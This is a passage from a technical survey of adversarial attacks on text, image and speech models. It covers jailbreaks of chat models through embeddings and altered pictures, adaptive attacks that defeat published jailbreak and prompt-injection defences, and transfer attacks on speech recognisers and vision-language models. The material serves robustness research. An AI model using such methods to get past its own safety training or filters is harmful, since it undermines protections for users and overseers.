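The attacks' low success rate on Vicuna suggested that its safety training worked, but it could also mean that the attacks were too weak to find inputs that would have succeeded. To tell which, the researchers tested the attacks on a problem they knew had a solution.

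Researchers placed many random token sequences before short Wikipedia passages and recorded how GPT-2 continued the text. They then picked continuations that appeared only about once in a million tries. At least one input was known to produce each continuation, so a good attack should have found one.

The stronger attack solved 11.1% of the problems and the weaker one 3.1%. Even when they could choose ten times as many tokens, they solved only 30.6% and 9.5%. Brute force solved 100%, though only because the researchers had used it to make the problems. Random guessing had found inputs that a more sophisticated attack missed, which is one of the warning signs Athalye and colleagues had listed for images.

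Because the test used GPT-2 and harmless continuations, it proves only that these attacks can miss inputs that work, not that such inputs existed for Vicuna.

The researchers then attacked models that accept pictures. They used up to 500 steps of projected gradient descent to change the pixels until the model wrote the chosen phrase. The attack succeeded every time on every model they tried. Two of the models, Mini GPT-4 and LLaVA, use Vicuna to produce their answers, and Mini GPT-4's developers had left Vicuna's weights unchanged when they added the image encoder. The average L2 change ranged from 0.86 for LLaVA to 3.91 for LLaMA Adapter.

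The comparison was uneven because the text attacker had 30 tokens, while the picture attacker had no effective limit on the size of the change. The starting pictures were also random noise, so there was no object for a person to recognise before or after the attack. A user who wants to get past a model's safety training doesn't need the picture to look like anything, but these conditions mean that the 100% success rate isn't comparable with the success rates of faint changes to photographs.

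Carlini and colleagues conjectured that better text attacks would also make safety-trained models produce harmful output. The image attacks had shown that some vectors could make the language model do this, and the GPT-2 test had shown that existing text attacks missed solutions. But the image attacks don't show that text could have the same effect, because an image encoder can produce vectors that no typed token can. A language model might be safe for every possible text and still produce harmful output when given those vectors.

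*Soft Prompt Threats* (Schwinn, Dobre and colleagues, 2024) reports that a new automated text attack strongly supported the conjecture later in 2023, with success rates of 99.0% on Vicuna and 56.0% on Meta's Llama 2.

### Attacking the vectors instead of the words

Researchers can find out how much protection tokens give by letting the attacker bypass them. Schwinn and colleagues let the attacker change a model's input vectors directly, with the same kind of gradient steps that work on images. The language model and the attacker's aim are the same as in a text attack, but the changed vectors no longer have to match real tokens.

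When Schwinn and colleagues built a separate attack for each harmful instruction, the success rate was 100% on every model except Vicuna, where it was 99.4% when the attacker controlled a single vector. They also report that their method was orders of magnitude faster than earlier text attacks. A single set of vectors, built using half of the instructions, worked on nearly all of the other half.

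These rates count an attack as successful on an instruction if any of several tries worked. In one case, this raised the rate from 68.5% to 100%, so it may explain part of the gap between these rates and the 56.0% for typed text on Llama 2. The researchers judged success partly by checking that the reply contained no stock refusal such as "Sorry". They also did not limit how far the attack could move the vectors.

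The attack only works for someone running the model themselves, because a chat window doesn't accept vectors. *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Large Language Models* (2023) adds that the vectors don't carry over directly to other models, because each model has its own embeddings. A person with the weights could also retrain the model to stop refusing, but Schwinn and colleagues found that attacking the vectors took less computation and worked at least as well. The difficulty of attacking through text therefore does little to protect open models.

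Attacking a model by typing text is harder than changing its input vectors because the attacker has fewer inputs to choose from and cannot follow a gradient in small steps. Schwinn and colleagues' experiment changes both of these conditions at once.

### How many bits of control an attack needs

Fort's experiments help to separate these two reasons. Fort asked how many bits an attacker must control in the input to fix one bit of the output, and called this number the attack resistance. For an attack on vectors it is

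$$\chi = \frac{d\,p}{\kappa \log_2 V},$$

where $d$ is the number of values in each vector, $p$ is the number of bits per value, $V$ is the size of the vocabulary and $\kappa$ is the number of output tokens the attacker can dictate by controlling one input vector. Fort measured $\kappa$ by asking for longer and longer strings of random tokens until the attack worked only half the time.

In the smallest model of the Pythia family, changing a single 8,192-bit vector was enough to control about 24 output tokens. Each token comes from a vocabulary of 50,304 and carries 15.6 bits, so the controlled output totals about 378 bits. Dividing 8,192 by 378 gives a resistance of about 21.7. Resistance stayed between 15 and 25 across five Pythia models whose sizes differ by a factor of 40. Two Microsoft models, Phi-1 and Phi-1.5, had higher resistances of 49.0 and 26.8.

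Fort then attacked the smallest Pythia model by replacing tokens, trying every token in the vocabulary at one position after another. Controlling one output token took about eight input tokens, a resistance of 8.3. Replacing tokens gave the attacker about 525 times fewer bits than changing vectors, and about 200 times less control over the output. The smaller number of choices therefore accounts for most of the disadvantage of replacing tokens, and each bit gave the attacker more control than it did when changing vectors.

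The advantage per bit may not be real, because the two resistances would be equal if the model effectively used only about 6 of the 16 bits in each value.

Fort's figures allow a rough comparison between a picture and a passage of text. If each bit of output takes 15 to 25 bits of input, an attacker who controls the 12,560 bits in a small colour picture could dictate about 34 to 56 tokens of a language model's answer. With the 299 bits in twenty freely chosen tokens, the attacker could dictate two or three.

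By the same arithmetic, the thirty tokens in Carlini and colleagues' test should be enough to dictate three or four tokens of output, and their abusive phrases had one to three. This fits their suspicion that working inputs existed and the attacks failed to find them. However, Fort's models had no safety training, and such training might raise the number of tokens needed.

Attacking a classifier requires much less control over its output. Choosing one of ten image labels takes 3.3 bits, or about 83 bits of input at a resistance of 25, and the attacker has 150 times that in the picture. Choosing between "positive" and "negative" takes one bit, or about 8 bits of input at the resistance for tokens, and swapping up to four words in a 20-word sentence gives the attacker 26 bits. By this estimate, undefended image and text classifiers should both be easy to attack.

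But counting bits can't predict how well a defence works. The best CIFAR-10 network still labels 73.71% of pictures correctly when the attacker controls about 3,800 bits for each bit of the answer. Fort expected adversarial training to change the resistance. He didn't test attacks under the usual condition for images, a limit on the size of the change. His models were also small, with at most 2.8 billion weights.

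### What text defences achieve

Adversarial training helps text networks, as it does image networks. When Ebrahimi and colleagues trained their news classifier on texts with characters changed by HotFlip, the attack success rate fell from 98.16% to 69.32%. Training on random character changes lowered it only to 95.63%, and adding noise to the embeddings during training lowered it to 87.43%. Protection against small changes to the embeddings therefore carried over only partly to real changes in the text.

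If the success rate counts only stories the network had classified correctly, its robust accuracy rose from about 2% to 28%. Its error rate on unaltered stories fell slightly, from 8.27% to 7.65%, whereas the defended image networks made more errors on unaltered images. The training attack was weaker than the test attack, which may have limited the gain in robust accuracy.

Many defences for chat models leave the model unchanged and add a filter or extra instructions. In *Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models*, Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025) show that how well these defences perform depends greatly on whether the attack takes them into account. They tested four such defences on Llama 3, another open model from Meta, by appending 20 tokens to each of 50 harmful requests. The defended versions refused 98% to 100% of the requests when the attack was built against the undefended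 model, but all four refused 0% when it was built against the complete defended system.

The researchers counted an attack as successful if the reply contained none of a fixed list of refusal phrases, so some of the successful attacks may have produced harmless nonsense. Even so, the contrast resembles what happened with image defences, which had seemed safe mostly because the attacks used to test them were weak.

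In a shorter test against one of the filters, the attack on Llama 3 also worked better without gradients, succeeding on 88.0% of requests compared with 42.7% when it used the gradient to choose tokens. The success rate with gradients varied from 4% to 82% between runs, and the filter may have made the gradient less useful. Still, the result is further evidence that an estimate like HotFlip's can poorly predict the effect of changing a whole token.

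*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 published defences, some against jailbreaks and others against prompt injection, in which someone plants instructions in a web page or document that the model will read for a user. In their original evaluations, most of these defences had attack success rates near zero. Attacks adapted to each defence succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them.

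Two of the prompt-injection defences are meant to keep the model following the user's request. One marks which text to trust, and the other repeats the request after the untrusted text. A fixed set of known attacks succeeded as little as 1% of the time against them, but an automated search adapted to the defences succeeded more than 95% of the time. Entrants in an online competition of over 500 people also found 265 successful attacks on the first defence and 178 on the second.

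Nasr and colleagues write that simple algorithms such as projected gradient descent break image defences far more effectively than people can, but that skilled people still routinely beat algorithms at attacking chat models, where gradient methods remain unreliable. A researcher who tests both kinds of network with gradient attacks alone will therefore tend to overestimate the safety of text networks.

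The amount of computation an attack needs differs as well. Nasr and colleagues note that one well-known text attack makes 512 queries at each of 500 steps, or 256,000 in all, to choose 20 tokens. Carlini and colleagues' image attack needed at most 500 steps. Nasr and colleagues gave their attackers plenty of computing power because they wanted to know whether each defence could be broken at all. Their success rates of over 90% therefore don't measure how much time or computing power an ordinary attacker would need. They also used different tests for different defences, so their figures can't be used to rank the defences.

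*Beyond Pattern Matching* (2026) argues for combining detectors that work on different principles, since an attacker would have to evade all of them at once. It also cites an earlier study by Zhan and colleagues, in which adaptive attacks got past all eight prompt-injection defences tested, each more than half the time. *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (2026) extends adaptive testing to programs that browse the web by looking at pages. Its attacker knows how the defence works but doesn't have the weights, and gets at most ten rounds of queries for each attack.

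### Guarantees for text

Randomized smoothing can prove robustness for text as well as images. Chen and colleagues apply it to detectors of harmful requests. Their system makes many copies of a request, hides each token in each copy with probability $\beta$, and counts how many copies the detector flags as harmful.

Suppose the detector flags a share $p$ of the copies, and an attacker then replaces $d$ tokens. In a share $\beta^d$ of the copies, the masks happen to hide every replaced token, so those copies look just as they would have without the attack. In the worst case the detector misses the harm in all the others. The share it still flags is therefore at least

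$$p_{\mathrm{adv}} \ge p - (1 - \beta^d).$$

When $\beta$ is 0.1 and an attacker replaces two tokens, the masks hide both in only 1% of copies. Even a detector that flagged every copy of the original request would be guaranteed to flag only 1% of copies after the attack. The system therefore can't require a majority of copies to be flagged. Chen and colleagues treat a request as harmful if the detector flags at least about one copy in 22,000. With that threshold, the masks can never guarantee safety against more than four replacements, because they hide five replaced tokens in only one copy in 100,000.

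For a detector based on OpenAI's GPT-4o, the guarantee covered an average of 2.00 replaced tokens when the system used masks and 2.02 when it substituted random tokens. Both are close to the highest possible average, which Chen and colleagues estimated by hand at 2.12. That limit is low because replacing a few words of a short request can remove its harmful meaning. When they lengthened the requests by repeating each one five times, the limit rose to 14.60, but a detector based on Llama 3 reached only 6.84.

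They also tested requests with 20 repetitions of a padding string at the end, where an attacker might add text. With random substitution, the guarantee for the Llama 3 detector covered an average of 6.41 replaced tokens. It doesn't cover added text of any length, and the attack that defeated the four defences used 20 tokens. The guarantees apply only to the detector, not to how the chat model would answer a request that got past it.

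These results depend on the low threshold. When Chen and colleagues raised it to 10% of copies, the average guarantee for global token replacements fell to zero. They chose the threshold by checking harmless prompts, but didn't measure its false alarm rate on a separate set. The calculation is also slow because they used a million copies of each request. In a sample of their settings, using 10,000 copies would have reduced the average guarantee with masks from 1.64 tokens to 1.39.

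## Testing deployed systems that the attacker cannot inspect

Companies often keep their networks' weights private. An attacker then has to build the input on another model and hope that it transfers to the target, or submit inputs to the target and learn from its outputs. If the network takes its input from a microphone or a camera, the attack may also have to work after being played through a loudspeaker or printed. No modality is the easiest to attack in all these respects. Text is the easiest to deliver. Image attacks often transfer when the attacker will accept any wrong label, while attacks that force a speech recogniser to output a whole chosen sentence mostly don't. Pictures that jailbreak one chat model also rarely work on another, although pictures that make a chat model misdescribe what it sees can transfer very well.

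### Image attacks on an unseen classifier

The surrogate is the model on which an attacker builds the input. *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification* (Wang, Ge and colleagues, 2026) compared many attacks using the same surrogate, ResNet-50, and the same 1,000 photographs. The attacks were untargeted and could change each colour value by up to 16 levels. ResNet-50, VGG-16 and Inception-v3 are convolutional networks, while ViT and Swin are transformers, a different design.

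| Attack | ResNet-50 (surrogate) | VGG-16 | Inception-v3 | ViT | Swin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten gradient steps | 99.6% | 36.5% | 17.7% | 7.5% | 15.7% |
| The same, with momentum | 99.9% | 57.9% | 37.4% | 14.5% | 28.1% |
| Momentum and variance tuning | 99.6% | 70.8% | 57.3% | 31.9% | 53.5% |
| GRA, a stronger gradient attack | 97.5% | 84.6% | 81.9% | 46.3% | 70.9% |

All four attacks almost always fool the surrogate, so a white-box test would show little difference between them. On ViT, however, the best attack succeeds six times as often as the worst.

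Momentum helps because the attacker no longer follows each new gradient exactly. Each step follows a running total,

$$g_{t+1} = \mu g_t + \frac{\nabla_x L(x_t, y)}{\|\nabla_x L(x_t, y)\|_1},$$

where $\mu$ sets how much of the earlier directions to keep. A direction that keeps coming up builds up in the total, and one that appears once fades. Variance tuning also takes account of the gradients at nearby points. Both make the attack depend less on quirks of the surrogate that other networks don't share.

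A single large step fooled ViT 11.9% of the time, more often than ten small steps did. In a transfer test, this can happen because the ten steps fitted the surrogate too closely, although Athalye and colleagues list it as a sign of a broken attack in white-box tests.

These rates come from attacks with a limit of 16 levels, four times the one on the ImageNet leaderboard, and they count every wrong label, including mistakes the network would have made anyway. An adversarially trained network in the same test mislabelled 39.7% of the pictures from the basic attack and 49.7% of those from GRA, but much of that is probably ordinary error.

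Attacks transfer best between similar networks. *Is Robustness the Cost of Accuracy?* (2018) reports transfer rates close to 100% between versions of the same architecture with different numbers of layers, and much lower rates between some architectures. Transfer can also depend on direction. Attacks built on the VGG-16 network worked well on Inception-v2, but the reverse attacks did not work very well.

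Making a network output a chosen label (a targeted attack) is much harder than causing any wrong label (an untargeted attack). *Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks* (2016) found that untargeted examples made with existing methods transferred well between ImageNet networks, but few targeted ones did. The paper's new methods made a large share of targeted examples transfer, and some also worked on Clarifai, a commercial service with unknown training data and a different set of labels. But the targeted attack from an entry described in *Adversarial Attacks and Defences Competition* (2018) still transferred badly, while the same entry's untargeted success rates were near or above 90% on many undefended networks. *Evaluating Adversarial Attacks on ImageNet* (2021) also describes targeted transfer as far less successful than untargeted transfer.

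### Why chosen sentences did not transfer between recognisers

For speech, targeted transfer seemed impossible. Attacks on DeepSpeech-type recognisers failed to transfer even between two copies trained in the same way on the same data. Abdullah, Karlekar and colleagues (2022), in *Demystifying Limited Adversarial Transferability in Automatic Speech Recognition Systems*, tried to find out why by changing one part of a recogniser at a time.

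They couldn't do this with DeepSpeech itself, because the transfer rate stayed at 0% whatever they changed. Instead they built a very small recogniser, with about 250,000 weights, that transcribed one-second recordings of the numbers one to nine. Like DeepSpeech, it first used a fixed, hand-designed calculation to summarise the frequencies in each frame as mel-frequency cepstral coefficients (MFCCs), and then a recurrent network gave each frame a letter.

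The researchers trained five copies of the recogniser with identical settings. On each copy, they built attacks to turn every number into every other number, then tried them on the other four. They counted an attack as transferring only if the second copy also gave the chosen number. They did not limit the size of the changes, and they kept only attacks that the original copy classified as the chosen number with at least 99% confidence. The average transfer rate was 42%. They then retrained the recogniser, changing one thing at a time.

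| Change to the small recogniser | Targeted transfer rate |
|---|---|
| None | 42% |
| Pictures of handwritten numbers instead of sound | 19% |
| Learned layers instead of MFCCs | 60% |
| A convolutional layer instead of the recurrent one | 88% |
| One label for the whole recording instead of a letter per frame | 99% |
| 30 possible words instead of nine | 19% |
| Four numbers per recording instead of one | 4% |

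The 19% for pictures isn't evidence that images resist transfer better than sound, because the researchers had flattened each picture into a single line of 16,384 values and fed it through the speech pipeline, including MFCCs. This left neighbouring pixels far apart. When they trained ordinary image classifiers of about the same size on small pictures of digits, targeted attacks transferred 100% of the time.

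The 99% figure is more informative because it shows that, with one label per recording, spoken numbers were about as easy to attack through a surrogate as pictures of digits. Most of this small system's resistance came from having to produce a sequence of letters, and little came from the input being sound.

The fall to 4% for four numbers is also close to what probability predicts. If the attack on each number transferred 42% of the time, independently of the others, all four would transfer 3.1% of the time (0.42⁴). For a 15-word sentence, the same calculation gives about two in a million. Because researchers count an attack as a failure if even one word is wrong, a recogniser can seem almost immune to transfer even when each word is quite easy to change.

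Some of the other drops came partly from the five copies agreeing less often even on unaltered recordings. With 30 possible words, they agreed on 87% of these recordings instead of 92%. Abdullah and colleagues think this difference is too small to explain the whole fall from 42% to 19%. They are probably right, but the experiment doesn't separate the two effects.

The results are harder to carry over to full-size systems. The researchers trained several recognisers without recurrent layers on LibriSpeech, and none of the attacks transferred, although removing those layers had doubled the transfer rate in the small system. They attribute this to the size of the models and the variety of possible sentences. They add that a general-purpose recogniser needs long outputs and a large vocabulary, and conclude that real recognisers will probably keep resisting this kind of attack.

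### Pretraining brings transfer back

*Watch What You Pretrain For* (Olivier, Abdullah and Raj, 2022) soon cast doubt on that prediction. It studied recognisers that developers first train on large amounts of speech without transcripts. During this self-supervised stage, the network learns to predict hidden parts of a recording from the rest. Developers then train it to transcribe, using a smaller set of recordings with transcripts.

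The researchers altered 85 LibriSpeech recordings, giving each a target sentence of similar length. They used two such recognisers, Wav2Vec2 and HuBERT, as surrogates at once and a third to decide when to stop, so that the attack wouldn't fit one model too closely. The added sound had about a thirtieth of the speech's amplitude. They then played the same recordings to 12 other recognisers, including these:

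| Recogniser | Speech used for self-supervised training | Match with the chosen sentence | Damage to the correct transcript |
|---|---|---|---|
| HuBERT, extra large | Same source as the surrogates | 80.9% | 100% |
| Data2Vec, large | Closely related | 66% | 100% |
| Wav2Vec2, base | Closely related | 55.7% | 100% |
| WavLM, base | A wider mix | 21.7% | 100% |
| Wav2Vec2, large | A different collection | 19.7% | 100% |
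| SpeechBrain transformer | None | 6.5% | 90.6% |

The match is one minus the word error rate measured against the attacker's sentence, so 80.9% means that about four words in five came out as the attacker wanted. If word errors were independent, a ten-word sentence would come out perfectly only 12% of the time, so even this result would look much weaker under Carlini and Wagner's exact-match rule. The last column is the word error rate against what the speaker said, capped at 100%.

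Other differences between the recognisers could have caused the pattern, so Olivier and colleagues trained Wav2Vec2 networks from scratch, without the self-supervised stage. This time, they measured how closely the letters of the output matched the target sentence. Two unrelated sentences typically match by 15% to 20% on this measure, so only higher figures suggest that an attack worked. Attacks from three fully trained, self-supervised surrogates reached only 7% to 11% on the smaller of the networks trained from scratch. Attacks from two of the same surrogates reached about 43% on a pretrained network that made about as many ordinary mistakes, so the difference in accuracy doesn't explain the result.

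They argue that an attack is harder to transfer when the attacker's goal is more specific. There are about 10²⁶ sequences of five English words, but only ten labels in CIFAR-10. To force one exact sentence, the attacker has to control many of the features that the surrogate uses, and the attack transfers only if the target uses most of the same ones. Two networks trained only to transcribe can use quite different features, because speech contains a lot of redundant information. Networks trained to predict missing sound have to learn much more of what is in the recording, so they may share more features. The researchers present this last step as a hypothesis and don't measure how many features the networks share.

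The researchers tested how the attacker's goal affects transfer for both images and speech. On CIFAR-10, attacks that forced a network's top label transferred more than 30% of the time. When the attack had to fix the order of several top labels, the transfer rate fell to about 10%, no better than chance, although the attack still worked over 95% of the time on the surrogate. For speech, they made the goal easier by trying only to add the word "But" to the start of the transcript. This attack transferred 18% of the time between five recognisers that had no self-supervised training, whereas earlier work had found 0% transfer for whole sentences.

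These experiments come about as close as any in the literature to matching the goals for pictures and speech. The gap between "more than 30%" and 18% is much smaller than the gap between 100% and zero that comparisons of digits with sentences suggest. The networks and limits differ, so even this smaller gap may not be due to modality.

*A Modularized Approach to Study the Security of Automatic Speech Recognition Systems* (2021) does not accept that speech attacks fail to transfer. It argues that how well the change to the audio survives noise may matter more than how similar the two models are. It cites CommanderSong, an attack built on the Kaldi recogniser that also worked on a system from the Chinese company iFlytek. But CommanderSong hides its commands in music, and Olivier and colleagues object that this isn't the same as a faint change to speech.

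### Wrong transcripts transfer more easily

An attacker who only wants to make the transcript wrong is more likely to succeed, at least against a recogniser built from a public model. Many organisations take a public model such as Whisper, train it further on their own recordings and keep the result private. *TransferBreaker* tests whether this protects them, using an attacker who has the public model's weights and never submits anything to the private one. Across four public models and three languages (Polish, Portuguese and Arabic), the attack raised the average word error rate from 16.4% to 92.6%. Training the private model on up to 1,000 hours of speech did not remove the weakness.

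The attack could add sound with up to about 1/22 of the speech's amplitude, which is louder than in Olivier and Raj's untargeted test on Whisper. Still, keeping a model's weights private gives an organisation little protection against this attack if the attacker can work out which public model it started with.

The defence in *TransferBreaker* relies on the attacker and the defender both starting from the same public model. The defender builds adversarial examples on that model, trains the private model to transcribe them correctly, and takes other steps to keep the private model's internal features stable. This lowered the average error rate under attack to 27.8%. An early version gave limited protection against an attacker who trained a surrogate with the same defence. A later version added examples built from both models' gradients to address this, but it protected somewhat less well against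 the simpler attack.

Quiet changes to the sound transfer much less well between unrelated recognisers. Jin, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Boosting the Transferability of Audio Adversarial Examples with Acoustic Representation Optimization*, say that most speech attacks don't transfer because researchers build them on one particular model. In *Beyond Waveform Robustness*, several standard attacks built on Whisper small often had almost no effect on HuBERT and Wav2Vec2. The paper's own attack changes a network's description of the speech and then generates new sound from it. On undefended models, it raised the word error rate to 75.4% on Whisper small, 53.0% on Whisper large, 42.1% on Wav2Vec2 and 39.8% on HuBERT. This attack has no limit on added noise, so these figures can't be compared with the usual ones for images.

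In *Time Shuffle*, Deng, Ye and colleagues (2026) looked for features that different recognisers share. They cut each speech sound into three pieces and shuffled them. This made the recordings unintelligible to people, but one recogniser's word error rate rose only from 2% to 20%. They concluded that recognisers depend heavily on very short stretches of sound, and built attacks that still work after such shuffling. They report that this improved transfer between recognisers by about 23%.

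### Two goals for pictures sent to chat models

Chat models give the most confusing evidence on transfer, because two studies of altered pictures seem to contradict each other.

Schaeffer, Valentine and colleagues (2024), in *Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models*, tested more than 40 open models that take images and text. For each attack, they computed one image meant to make a model answer many different harmful requests. Each image worked on the model it was built on, usually within 500 gradient steps, whether or not developers had trained that model to refuse. It had little or no effect on other models, even ones with the same image encoder or the same language model. An image built to work on eight models at once worked on all eight but on none outside the group.

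The researchers got some transfer only between near-identical models. In one experiment, four models had the same starting weights, and three had seen extra training data. A picture built on the first model raised the score for harmful answers on the other three from about 15% to between 40% and 60%, compared with about 87.5% on the first. In another experiment, the picture gradually stopped working as they kept training the attacked model on the same data. But a picture built on eight close relatives of one target worked on that target almost as well as a direct attack. The researchers claim only that serious efforts at transfer mostly failed, not that transfer is impossible.

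In *A Frustratingly Simple Yet Highly Effective Attack Baseline*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2025) tried to make OpenAI's closed models GPT-4.5, GPT-4o and o1 describe a different picture from the one a person would see. They used three open versions of CLIP as surrogates and reported success rates above 90% on each OpenAI model. An earlier attack with a similar aim succeeded 22% of the time on Google's Bard.

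The two attacks have very different requirements. To cause a misdescription, the attacker has to make the image encoder represent one picture as if it were a picture of something else. Encoders from different companies all have to recognise ordinary objects, so they probably represent them in similar ways. Li and colleagues used this similarity by including recognisable details of the second picture in the change they made to the first. When earlier attacks failed, the closed models often gave vague answers such as "blurry" or "abstract", which suggests that they had detected something in the picture but couldn't identify it.

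A jailbreak picture only has to produce vectors that push one particular language model into answering, and it doesn't have to represent anything. Another model, or the same model after more training, may respond to those vectors differently. This would explain why sharing an encoder didn't help Schaeffer and colleagues, though they say they have no clear account of the cause. Their goal was also harder, because one picture had to work for many requests, while Li and colleagues could build a new picture for each target description.

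An attack that makes a chat model misdescribe a picture is still a real problem for someone who relies on the model to describe photographs, or for a company that uses it to check uploaded pictures, but it isn't evidence that pictures can switch off a closed model's safety training. Later work may narrow the difference, since *Toward Universal and Transferable Jailbreak Attacks on Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports image jailbreaks that do transfer and attributes the earlier failures to overfitting to the surrogate.

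For text, Schaeffer and colleagues cite a 2023 attack by Zou and colleagues, who built jailbreaks on open models and used them successfully on GPT-4, Claude 2 and Bard. Taken at face value, this makes text the easier route into a closed chat model. Carlini and colleagues found the opposite in white-box tests, where image attacks always worked and text attacks hardly ever did. However, Schaeffer and colleagues also cite Meade and colleagues as a reason for caution about the transfer claim, and the text and image studies used different models.

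### How many queries an attack takes

Transfer attacks can work without querying the target. When they fail, an attacker can instead learn from the target's answers to queries. The number of queries then matters because services charge for them and may block suspicious accounts.

If the service reports probabilities, the attacker can calculate the loss and estimate the gradient one value at a time:

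$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial x_i} \approx \frac{L(x + h e_i) - L(x)}{h}.$$

Here $h e_i$ is a small change to only the $i$-th value. One estimate of the whole gradient takes 3,073 queries for a 32 by 32 colour picture, 16,001 for a second of sound and 150,529 for a 224 by 224 colour picture. Ten gradient steps on the larger picture would take about 1.5 million queries. A good image attack needs far fewer queries than this simple method. For example, AutoAttack's fourth method changes a whole square of pixels at once, which tests thousands of values with one query, and keeps the change if it helps.

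Text has fewer parts for an attacker to try changing. TextFooler needed an average of 166 queries for a 20-word sentence, or about eight per word. Across all five datasets it needed between five and nine per word, so the number of queries grows roughly in proportion to the text's length. An attacker would have needed more queries for each success under Morris and colleagues' stricter limits on how much the meaning can change.

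TextFooler also relies on the network's confidence in each label, but many deployed filters only accept or reject a message. If deleting a word lowers the confidence from 99% to 70%, the attacker can tell that the word matters, but these filters wouldn't reveal the drop. Image attackers have the same problem when they see only the final label, and researchers treat attacks under this condition as a separate category.

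For speech, Abdullah and colleagues wrote in 2022 that attacks based on repeated queries had not succeeded against real-world recognisers. They recommend signal-processing attacks instead, which exploit the step that extracts frequencies, need fewer queries and take seconds. These attacks can garble the transcript of speech that still sounds clean, but they can't yet make such speech produce a transcript the attacker chooses. To get a chosen transcript, the attacker has to use audio that sounds like noise to a person.

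A user of a chat model can also ask again. Allowing five attempts instead of one raised the success rate of Yang and colleagues' spoken questions from 51% to 69%. If every attempt had an independent 51% chance of success, five attempts would have succeeded on 97% of questions. The actual rate was lower because some questions are much harder than others, and a few more tries on those gain little.

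### What a room and a camera take away

Many speech recognisers listen through a microphone. If an attacker plays the altered recording $x + \delta$ through a loudspeaker, the microphone picks up roughly

$$m = h * (x + \delta) + n,$$

where $n$ is background noise and $h$ describes how the loudspeaker and the room change the sound. The symbol $*$ means that the microphone receives many delayed and weakened copies added together. An echo that travels 3.4 metres further than the direct sound arrives about 10 milliseconds later, which is 160 samples at DeepSpeech's sampling rate. A change that depends on exact values at exact moments can easily fail.

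The success rate of Qin and colleagues' masked changes fell from 100% to zero in a simulated room, while GhostPrefix's everyday sounds worked nearly as often through a loudspeaker as without one. GhostPrefix probably held up better because it gives up hiding its sounds from people, and because it has to work whatever the speaker says next, so it can't depend on a precise match with the speech.

An attacker can prepare for the room by averaging over many simulated ones:

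$$\max_\delta \; \mathbb{E}_{r \sim R}\left[\log p\big(t \mid r(x + \delta)\big)\right].$$

Each $r$ is one possible room or loudspeaker, and $t$ is the chosen transcript. This is the same idea as averaging over random defences. It usually makes the attack easier to notice, because a change that works in many conditions tends to be larger, as Carlini and Wagner found with added noise.

A camera causes similar problems for faint patterns. Suppose an attacker designs a pattern for a 224-pixel-wide picture of a traffic sign, prints it on a sign 75 cm wide and waits for a car whose camera covers 60 degrees with 1,920 pixels. At 30 metres, the sign is about 42 pixels wide in the camera's picture, so each camera pixel averages about 28 pixels of the design. If the pattern changed each pixel independently, this averaging would shrink a typical change of 8 levels to about 1.5. *Is Robustness the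 Cost of Accuracy?* found that resizing altered pictures could greatly reduce the success of transfer attacks, even without a camera.

Attackers therefore tend to print patches or stickers with strong colours and large shapes. Such a patch is limited in area but not in how much it changes each pixel, so its success rate isn't comparable with results for attacks that change each pixel by at most 8 levels.

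A car also sees the same sign many times as it approaches. Suppose a patch fools the classifier in 60% of frames, and the car remembers a sign once it has read it correctly. If the frames were independent, the patch would fool the classifier ten times in a row only 0.6% of the time. Frames resemble each other, so the true figure would be higher. Even so, a high success rate on single photographs can overstate the danger to a complete traffic-sign system. If the car instead acted on a single wrong reading, the patch would almost always succeed.

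Attack images sent over the internet are disrupted less before they reach the model. Services may resize or compress them, but Li and colleagues' images worked on commercial models despite any processing those models apply.

Attacks in text are easier to deliver intact than attacks in images or speech, because computers copy character codes exactly. A sentence on a web page normally reaches the network just as the attacker wrote it, without the distortion that echoes cause in speech or blurring causes in images. A system may still cut a page short or remove hidden text, and some programs process a picture of the page instead of its text, but the attacker can plan for these steps without making the sentence more conspicuous.

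### The order under each obstacle

| Obstacle | Easiest to attack first | How firm the order is |
|---|---|---|
| Transfer, any wrong output | No clear order between images and speech | Both transfer well between related models; the measures differ |
| Transfer, one chosen output | Images, then speech | Firm for one label against a whole sentence; weak when the goals are similar |
| Transfer, jailbreaks | Text, then images | Weak; contested for text, and newer work reports transfer for images |
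| Queries | Text, then images, then speech | Weak; the counts depend heavily on the method and the goal |
| Delivery | Text, then images and speech together | Firm for text; images and speech lack a matched test |

Speech comes last in two of these rows mainly because researchers tried to make the systems output whole sentences. A voice assistant that accepts only a few commands is closer to Abdullah and colleagues' single-label recogniser, where 99% of attacks transferred, than to a system that transcribes meetings. The failed attacks on DeepSpeech are therefore weak evidence that such an assistant is safe.

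## Attacking one model through text, pictures and sound

The kind of input that is easiest to attack differs between chat models. In a 2024 test that tried thousands of random variations of each harmful request, GPT-4o eventually answered 87% of the requests in text, about 71% in speech and 56% in pictures. Gemini 1.5 Pro answered most often when the requests were spoken. The order also varies across tests of newer models, and it can change with the attack or the test questions.

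### What a test on one model holds fixed

An image classifier and a speech recogniser differ in design, training data and task, as well as in the kind of input they take. Some chat models accept text, pictures and sound, so a researcher can send one model the same harmful request in each form and count the harmful answers. This comparison is cleaner because the model and the attacker's goal stay the same.

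The attacks can still differ in quality. Carlini and colleagues' picture attacks always worked on models built around Vicuna, while their text attacks mostly failed, probably because the searches for attack text were poor. Researchers may also allow more tries for one kind of input than for another, or use different rules for what counts as a harmful answer. *Audio Jailbreaks in Large Audio-Language Models* (2026) says the settings of existing speech studies vary too much for direct comparison.

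A request's meaning can also change with its form. An illustration rarely means exactly what the written request means, so Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Omni-Safety under Cross-Modality Conflict*, put the same words into text, pictures, video and speech. To check whether the meaning stayed the same inside Qwen2.5-Omni, an open omni-model from Alibaba, they compared its internal vectors for each form with those for the text. The cosine similarity stayed above 0.85 in most layers when the words were the same, but fell to about 0.6 for computer-generated illustrations.

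When the wording was held fixed and each request came in a single form, Qwen2.5-Omni refused more than 90% of requests in every form. When the researchers divided each request between two forms, such as text and a picture, it refused about 75%, and another open model, MiniCPM-o 2.6, refused about 50%. Wang and colleagues attribute the drop to the combination of modalities. But dividing a request also removes some words from the sentence, which might by itself make the request harder to recognise as harmful. Testing requests divided between two pieces of text would show how much of the drop comes from the division.

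### Harmful requests without an attack

Peng, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *JALMBench*, put 246 harmful requests to 12 models that accept both text and speech. On average, the models gave harmful answers to 21.5% of the spoken requests and 17.0% of the written ones.

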